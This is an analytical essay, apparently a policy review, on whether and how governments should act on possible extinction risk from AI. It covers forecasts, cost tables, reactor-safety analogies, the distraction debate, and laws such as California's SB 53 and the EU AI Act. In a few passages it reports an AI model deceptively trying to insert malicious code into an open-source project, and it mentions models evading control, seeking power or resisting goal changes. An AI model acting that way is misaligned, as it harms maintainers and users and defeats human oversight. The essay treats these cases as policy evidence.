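An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who was right about AI progress. This works for forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think can be useful, but it works badly for forecasts of extinction.

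A reader's comment under the essay raises a stronger objection. If nobody can forecast the effects of superintelligence, how do Narayanan and Kapoor know that restricting AI development would be likely to increase existential risk, as they also claim? They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think whoever wants restrictions must prove the case. That rule is reasonable for a free society, but it determines who has to produce evidence, not how large the risk is. They still want governments to act, and favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

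Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to stop it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. If a 5 percent estimate already includes the effect of a great deal of safety work, it can't be used to show that the work is unnecessary.

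Some evidence suggests that research could reduce the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82 percent contradicted each other. About 40 percent of the roots of these contradictions were disputes over what causes what, 26 percent were competing forecasts, 19 percent were disputes over current facts, and only 11 percent were differences in values.

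LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with many good AI systems to contain the bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure. Experiments can test parts of this dispute, such as how reliably one AI system catches another's misconduct, but they can't settle all of it. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and Koçak and colleagues don't expect such evidence to persuade the debaters. It may be more useful to officials who haven't taken a side.

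### What an uncertain probability does to a decision

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A government could spend $10 billion on safety research and inspections, which would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. Or it could delay the most advanced systems, which would cost the economy $2 trillion and cut the probability by half. Each policy's expected saving is the initial probability, times the fraction of it that the policy removes, times the $100 trillion loss.

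| Probability of catastrophe without the policy | Expected saving from research and inspections (cost: $10 billion) | Expected saving from delay (cost: $2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.38% | $38 billion | $190 billion |
| 0.005% | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The research breaks even at a risk of 0.1 percent and the delay at 4 percent. The research is therefore worth its cost at the surveyed researchers' 5 percent, at the 3 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave, and at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, where it still saves almost four times what it costs. Of these estimates, the delay is worth its cost only at 5 percent, and at the superforecasters' figure it costs far more than it saves. At 0.005 percent, neither policy is worth the money.

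Suppose an official can't tell whether the right figure is 5 percent or 0.005 percent. The expected saving depends on the average of the two, weighted by how plausible each is. The official would have to be about 98 percent sure of the lower figure before the research stopped being worthwhile. The mere possibility that the figure is a thousand times lower is therefore a poor reason to refuse a cheap precaution. Strong evidence for the lower figure would justify refusing, but nobody has produced any.

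The weakest numbers in this example are the estimates of what the policies achieve. If the research were as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, perhaps because it helped companies build more powerful systems sooner, its expected saving would be zero however probable the catastrophe was. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions might backfire weakens the case for acting more than their complaint that forecasts are unreliable.

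An official also needs to judge only whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, not its exact value. A doctoral researcher made roughly this argument in a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, suggesting that people start with the decision and work out what probability would change it. Some American national security leaders have in effect done so. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that 61 percent of respondents to the institute's 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

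### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd conclusions. If a stranger threatened to prevent the birth of ten thousand trillion future people, and officials thought there was one chance in a trillion that the threat was real, the expected loss would still be 10,000 lives. If the stranger demanded $1 billion, paying would cost $100,000 per life. By this reasoning, the government should pay, and should also pay the next stranger who makes the same threat. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else in life.

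Philosophers have proposed ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, or limiting how bad any outcome can be considered. Both proposals have awkward results. For example, a cut-off of one in a million would let people ignore a danger by dividing it into parts that each have a probability below the cut-off.

But the case for cheap precautions against AI doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. The $100 trillion in the example includes no future generations, and with 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The objection does defeat anyone who concedes that the chance is one in a billion and then appeals to the trillions of people who might otherwise live. It also gives everyone else a reason to ask for evidence of a mechanism before multiplying the probability by the stakes.

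### How governments handled reactor accidents

Governments already spend money on rare disasters. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, which is a 0.02 percent chance per century, yet in 1998 NASA set out to find nearly all asteroids of that size that come close. So a low probability alone does not justify ignoring a risk. But the asteroid estimate is based on thousands of smaller impacts and well-tested physics, and AI forecasts have no such basis.

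Nuclear power in 1957 is a closer match. The United States had almost no experience of large power reactors when the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the worst accident it could foresee. The Commission estimated that such an accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Some experts refused to put a number on the chance of a major accident because they thought any number would be meaningless. The others' estimates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

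Without waiting for a better estimate, regulators required containment buildings and kept large reactors away from cities, and Congress set up a compensation scheme. Since then, one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have released large amounts of radioactivity, in very roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, twenty times the experts' highest estimate, although the Chernobyl reactor had no American-style containment building. The precautions were useful even though the estimates were badly wrong. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside.

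AI differs from nuclear reactors in some important ways. Engineers in 1957 agreed on what a meltdown was and knew that a thick enough building would help. AI researchers still disagree about whether a superintelligent system would behave dangerously, and nobody knows how to reliably contain a system much more capable than its designers. A reactor accident also leaves survivors who can improve the next reactor. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor, but their makers can test them and fail safely.

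Caution about reactors also did harm. Stricter rules helped make nuclear power expensive, and some countries burned more coal instead. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents have.

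## The reasons that the same policies would do and that the subject distracts

A government could believe that superintelligence is coming and might be dangerous, and still have reasons to leave it out of policy. It might think that the problems AI already causes require almost the same measures, as the White House claimed in 2016. Or it might worry that talk of a future catastrophe takes attention and money away from those problems. Neither reason depends on the risk being small or remote, so better forecasts would not answer either.

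### The same-policies claim

Six days before the White House report came out, Baum (2016), a researcher on global catastrophes, wrote that nobody had to choose between addressing present and future AI, because some measures would help with both. Governments could build closer links with AI experts, and researchers could work on faults that weak and strong systems share. One such fault is that a machine can do harm as a side effect of the goal it was given. A drone that hunts terrorists might also kill civilians, and a superintelligent system for the stock market might attack people.

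Baum claimed that some measures serve both purposes, while the White House claimed that almost all useful measures do. Even a long list of shared measures can't establish the White House's claim, because it also requires that few other measures be worth adopting.

The table covers eight candidates. "Justified" means superintelligence could arrive within a few decades and people might lose control of it. "Not justified" means AI remains a powerful technology that people can control, though it still causes the kinds of harm seen today.

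| Measure | If the fears are justified | If they are not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Fund it on a large scale, including work on systems more capable than people | Fund it, mainly to fix the faults of present systems |
| Monitoring of progress | Measure abilities often, and decide in advance what each milestone would trigger | Measure abilities to plan for changes in jobs, crime and defence |
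| Security | Protect advanced models from foreign spies, and outside networks from the models | Protect models and public services from criminals and spies |
| Staff expertise | Hire people who understand AI | Hire people who understand AI |
| Incident reports | Require them, including for near misses inside laboratories | Require them, mainly when somebody gets hurt |
| Licensing of advanced models | Probably worth the cost | Mostly a burden, and a barrier to new companies |
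| Limits on capability | Possibly essential | Would give up useful products for little or nothing |
| Treaties | Needed, so that limits bind rival countries too | Useful for standards and weapons, but not for limits on capability |

The claim holds for the first five rows, at least in outline. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint essay by three forecasters who expect superintelligence fairly soon and Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't. They all supported alignment research, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that present AI systems should not control nuclear weapons or data centres, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They disagree about superintelligence about as much as anyone does, so their agreement is good evidence that support for these measures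 doesn't depend on expecting it.

But people can support the same policy and still differ greatly on how much it matters. A government that considers alignment research merely useful might spend $50 million a year on it, while one that thinks human survival depends on it might spend $5 billion. In the Asterisk essay, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one helpful tool among several, whereas the forecasters expect the other tools to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

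The claim fails for the last three rows of the table. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain how burdensome such measures could be. Rival developers can match the leading models within months, so a government trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to control which models companies publish, and even who may use them online. They compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Licences and limits on capability would be harmful mistakes if AI is like encryption, but if the fears are justified, they might be the only measures in the table that could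 stop a company from building a system nobody can control.

Other policies are attractive only if the fears are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence, accept that the right policy depends partly on whether they are correct. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists many "no regret" measures, such as early warning systems and reports of adverse events, which they expect to help whatever happens. They put open release of models and competition between AI companies in a separate group. They think these policies would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but concede that the same policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course. That would be difficult with open models, because anyone who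 has downloaded one can keep it.

Policymakers seem to behave as if it does. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) observes that people's views of where AI is heading shape, often implicitly, which risks and measures they put first. The last three rows suggest that they have reason to disagree.

### Measures that take years to prepare

The White House limited its claim to the near and medium term. It thought general AI was decades away, so it could assume that any special measures could wait. That assumption overlooks how long such measures take to prepare. Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs, and the treaty relied on inspectors from an agency founded eleven years earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the decades of diplomacy as a reason not to attempt the same with AI. They add that nuclear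 weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the techniques for building AI are widely known. But if a government might ever need a treaty on AI, the slowness of diplomacy is a reason to start early.

Taking the fears seriously can change policy long before any restriction takes effect, because restrictions need preparation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a licensing system takes eight years to design, test and staff, at $50 million a year. If the fears are justified, having the system ready on time is worth $100 billion more than starting eight years late, after allowing for operating costs. The $400 million spent on preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the system is above 0.4 percent. A government that took the fears seriously would start spending in the first year, while one that was sure they were baseless would not, even though neither would license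 anything for eight years.

Short timelines make the problem worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recommended starting with transparency laws and using the evidence they produce to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei estimates "powerful AI" is one or two years away, and governments rarely move that fast. Starting with measures that everyone supports makes sense if there is time for a next step.

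### What governments could have done in 2016

The White House's best defence is that in 2016 few measures aimed specifically at superintelligence were ready to adopt. A licensing law, for example, has to identify the systems that need a licence. The American executive order of 2023 could apply its strictest requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, because researchers had learned by then that more computing reliably made language models more capable. Officials in 2016 had no comparable way to identify such systems, and no tests for dangerous abilities.

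The people most worried about superintelligent AI did not offer many policies either. In the responses MIRI collected, the topics that Bostrom's institute called "shovel ready" were all research topics, and MIRI opposed broad regulation. If officials had asked alarmed and sceptical experts which AI laws to pass in 2017, the two groups might well have given similar answers.

Like Collingridge's dilemma, this defence is a better excuse for not passing laws than for not preparing. It also weakens over time, because licensing becomes practical once officials can identify and test the most capable models, and a government then has to judge whether the fears are justified before it can decide whether to require licences.

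The same-policies claim is also an odd reason for doing nothing. If safety research, audits and incident reports are right whether or not superintelligence is a serious risk, a government can adopt them without settling that question. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had still seen no concrete federal action on several measures that both camps supported, including audits, transparency requirements and legal protection for independent safety researchers.

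### The distraction argument

In a 2016 newspaper article that Baum quoted, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The complaint became much more common in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

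Critics often combine three complaints: the public and politicians can attend to only so much, money for research and regulation is limited, and AI companies benefit when people talk about future doom instead of the companies' present conduct. Evidence about one complaint may not help assess the others. For example, newspaper readers could still care about biased hiring software after reading an article on extinction, while a charitable foundation moved its grants from problems like that to extinction risk.

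Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.

The other premise is that talk that has these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present problems.

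Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 for producing historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor also signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

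The distraction argument depends on the two concerns competing, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule, because regulating current harms may also reduce future ones. They judge the claims behind the argument "largely unsupported", though they accept there could be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing.

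They are right that critics tend to assume cause and effect without showing it. But much of their own evidence is examples, which show only that politicians can deal with deepfakes while other people talk about extinction. Nobody knows how many more bills the governor would have signed if the subject had never come up. One of the six other authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so it helps that some evidence comes from people with no such connection.

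### The experiments on public attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the clearest case that limited public attention is a reason not to focus on extinction, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to converge on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, surveillance and disinformation may drop out of the debate.

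Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

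The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The test of distraction is what the same headlines did to people's views of immediate harms:

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
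| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | as above | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | as above | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June | as above | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their P values. After the adjustment, the only clear result in the table is an increase in concern.

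The May result on impact is the best evidence for distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower, though the difference narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment, which had a larger sample, did not reproduce this result. The June figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely. But the June experiment was not an exact repeat, because participants rated all the statements, whereas in May each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

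People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange if they took existential harm to mean human extinction. The ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how people would weigh the two kinds of harm.

These experiments provide little evidence about legislatures or budgets. They measure what people think just after reading five headlines, whereas critics worry about years of repetition. More importantly, participants can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction has less time for facial recognition. If limited time causes the distraction, these experiments will not detect it.

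News coverage can partly test whether the subject distracts, because editors have limited space. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines articles from 27 countries, none in Latin America. Societal risks ranked first, followed by legal risks, cognitive risks and harmful content. Existential risks ranked fifth of six types, ahead of environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with research papers and finds that journalists put more weight on tangible harms. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks in the papers but had a larger role in the news. Extinction has not dominated the coverage, but we can't tell from these rankings what journalists would have written about if they hadn't covered it.

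Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. If this argument is right, talk of extinction does not easily distract the public.

### Money and legislation

Richards and colleagues also argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study everything. They compare superintelligence with an asteroid strike, which could also end the human species but gets relatively little money because it is so unlikely. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because governments do pay astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids. Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue, and object only to making it a global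 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their objection depends on their view that the risk is extremely low, so it gives someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent no reason to accept their ranking.

Money for work on catastrophic risk reduces funding for work on AI bias only if it would otherwise have gone there. A research council with a fixed budget might move $20 million from bias to catastrophic risk, but a donor who would otherwise have funded pandemic prevention takes nothing from work on bias. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding and that public interest in the subject had grown or held steady. This suggests that funding for AI ethics did not collapse, but it could still be lower than it would have been without the attention to catastrophic risk.

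Researchers may be scarcer than money. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, have put significant sums into AI safety. He argues that young researchers follow the money and prestige. A doctoral student who spends five years on superintelligence can't spend those years studying the software that times warehouse workers' breaks. This is plausible, but O'Sullivan gives no figures for how many researchers have made that choice or what they would have studied instead.

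O'Sullivan gives more specific evidence from legislation. The 2023 American order mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on very large models and future systems. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Even the European Union's AI Act, which tries to regulate present harms, has a section on the systemic risks of general-purpose models. O'Sullivan concludes that political attention concentrates on speculative future systems. Other critics disagree about the European law. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) say that it focuses on present harms and that critical scholarship informed it.

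The California bill that the governor vetoed is equally ambiguous evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat the bill as a sign that fear of extinction is shaping policy, whereas Swoboda and colleagues treat the veto as a sign that it isn't. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers and found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to politics or the power of large companies. Their criticism of the papers is fair, but a review of papers can't show what regulators neglected as a result. They also count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, although his manifesto, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, attacks caution and regulation.

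A better test would compare how many hearings, staff and enforcement cases governments devoted to bias, surveillance and fraud before and after 2023, in countries that took up catastrophic risk and countries that didn't. Without evidence of this kind, the claim that discussing catastrophic risk distracts legislatures is possible but unproven.

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Mueller calls general AI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If that is right, any time governments spend on it is wasted, and nobody needs to work out how the two subjects compete. But this argument gives no reason to set the subject aside to anyone who accepts the first step of the case for catastrophe, that general AI is possible.

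### What companies gain

O'Sullivan's main charge is that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies that issue them. Sam Altman of OpenAI warns of danger while racing to build the technology, and the warning makes the company look like humanity's reluctant guardian. O'Sullivan argues that this role calls for enormous investment, light regulation and very few decision-makers. Meanwhile, content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, suffer psychological harm from viewing the worst material online so that AI systems can learn to filter it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent general AI skews many debates about what AI is doing to society.

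There is a good deal of truth in the charge that these warnings serve as marketing. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and investors have noticed. But marketing does not explain where the warnings came from. Turing, Wiener and Good gave theirs decades before any AI company could profit from them, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Business has not always wanted to spread alarm, either. The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House in 2016 that fears of rogue AI were a misunderstanding. Swoboda and colleagues add that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to publicise those risks.

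A company's motive for warning about a danger also doesn't show whether the warning is true. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Motive does matter when governments decide whose advice to take, and they shouldn't let a company that stands to profit write the rules alone. This applies especially to licensing, because a company that sincerely asks for it may still end up with fewer rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules restricting who may build powerful AI would reduce competition and leave only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs.

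O'Sullivan's best example supports both sides. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the company drops its talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. If so, people who fear loss of control should be more worried, because a board with formal power to restrain the company could not do so.

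### Attempts to join the two agendas

Several scholars have tried to end the quarrel. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term problems as disconnected, and that researchers who work on one have good reasons to take the other seriously. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, suggests distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. That would put people who study biased software on the same side as people who fear extinction.

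In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher recommend assessing a risk separately from the politics around it, so that distrust of the people who raise a danger doesn't determine how large others think it is. They warn that if the two camps keep fighting, governments may manage neither short-term nor long-term risks.

*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) makes the most practical proposal. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. Two legislators might both vote for a bill that requires companies to report AI incidents, one because chatbots have given people dangerous advice and the other because small failures could be early signs of a loss of control. The joint essay in Asterisk is a similar agreement between people who still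 expect very different futures.

Such agreements get harder when somebody has to write the details. The legislator who worries about bad advice might define an incident as an event that harms a user. Under that definition, nobody would have to report Claude Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a stranger's project, because the maintainer refused the code. The legislator who worries about control would consider that report one of the most important of the year. They could agree on a broader definition, which would mean more paperwork, but they would have to discuss their reasons to see why they needed it.

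Oldenburg and Papyshev are less hopeful about the existing camps. They compared one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They conclude that each camp treats part of the future as fixed and so narrows the choices. People who fear extinction push for central control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics of present AI doubt that reform can work at all. One text per camp is a small sample, and a manifesto is likely to be more rigid than the people who agree with it. O'Sullivan fiercely criticizes talk about superintelligence, yet suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Those proposals resemble the last rows of the table,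 but O'Sullivan bases them on a concern about democratic control that applies whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Open models are a harder case. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing models make sense for preventing an AI from escaping human control, but could hamper efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a monopoly could agree on audits, incident reports and better-trained officials, yet disagree on whether companies should be allowed to publish powerful models.

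## How governments took up the question after 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no policy proposal, which is partly why so many people could agree to it. But because the people building the most advanced systems had signed it, it was much harder for officials to blame the fear of superintelligence on novelists and celebrities, as they had been able to do in 2016.

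### Britain's risk paper and the Bletchley summit

The British government was among the first to respond. Officials at the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. They found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a future system could pose an existential threat if it was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. They added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, because the system would have to outpace safety measures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The paper carries a notice that it is not government policy.

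In 2016, Ryan Hagemann argued for dismissing the risk because no one had quantified it. The British officials knew hardly more than he did about its size, but they treated that uncertainty as a reason not to rule it out.

They also avoided the problem of definition that had let the House of Lords leave general AI out of its 2018 report. The experts' predictions for when general AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would. The officials noted that many of the people who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it. They decided that the label hardly mattered, because a system's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it. A system could be dangerous while still worse than people at many tasks. They did keep one older idea, writing that investing in safeguards for present systems was likely to be good preparation for some future risks. The White House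 had made a similar claim in 2016, but had not limited it to some risks.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech to accompany the paper. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he used the word "superintelligence". He also said that nobody should lose sleep over it, and that he would not rush to regulate something the government did not yet understand. He deferred regulation, but in the same speech he announced a new AI Safety Institute, which would give the government staff working to understand AI.

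In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through unintended problems in keeping AI aligned with what people want. The declaration does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it is not legally binding. It led to further summits and the International AI Safety Report. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

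President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. The order covered models that might, among other things, evade human control through deception. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The swing back towards opportunity

In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more weight on commercial opportunities and near-term risks. It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and made the distraction argument, writing that these concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. The committee's specialist adviser was Michael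 Wooldridge, whose evidence the Lords had cited in 2018 for the view that general AI had made little to no progress.

The committee took catastrophic risk more seriously. It used the term for events that would kill more than 1,000 people in Britain and do tens of billions in damage, a lower threshold than harm to a whole society. It thought such events unlikely within three years but could not rule them out. Members were troubled by the lack of agreed warning signs, which they called an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention. Although the committee accused ministers of worrying too much, it favoured more compulsion on testing than they did. It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

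The inquiry looked only three years ahead. In 2024 it was reasonable to think that superintelligence would not arrive by 2027, and that supports a claim about which problems to address first. But a three-year outlook is poor support for calling the risk itself exaggerated, since a danger can be ten years away and still be very large.

California's legislature passed a bill known as SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a small model making decisions in a hospital might be more dangerous than a large one answering trivia questions, and that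 the bill might make people feel safer than they were. This objection is fair for most harms but weaker for loss of control, because the most capable systems would be the hardest to stop, and in 2024 they were also among the most expensive.

The change of mood was clearest at the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, so part of its objection was that the declaration was too weak. Within days, however, it had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government dropped "safety" from its own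 institute's name that June. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

### The first binding rules

While heads of government were losing interest, EU officials were finishing rules negotiated in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for companies to show that they are obeying the Act.

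The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to consider whether a model might seek power, resist changes to its goals or automate AI research. Six years earlier, the EU's expert group had failed to agree on whether such things were risks. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

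California legislated next. On the day of the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics to help develop better rules, and their final report came out in June 2025. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it has applied since January 2026. Deferral worked here because somebody was responsible for proposing what to do next. The new law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law has no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits.

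New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The states acted despite some federal resistance, since Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

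These laws mostly require companies to explain their practices, and none of them limits how capable a system may become. The penalties are also small in the United States. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year. The EU can fine the same company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million.

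How a law defines an incident matters as much as the fine it sets. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Claude Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project seems to fall outside both clauses, because it injured nobody and the people it tried to deceive were outside the company that developed it.

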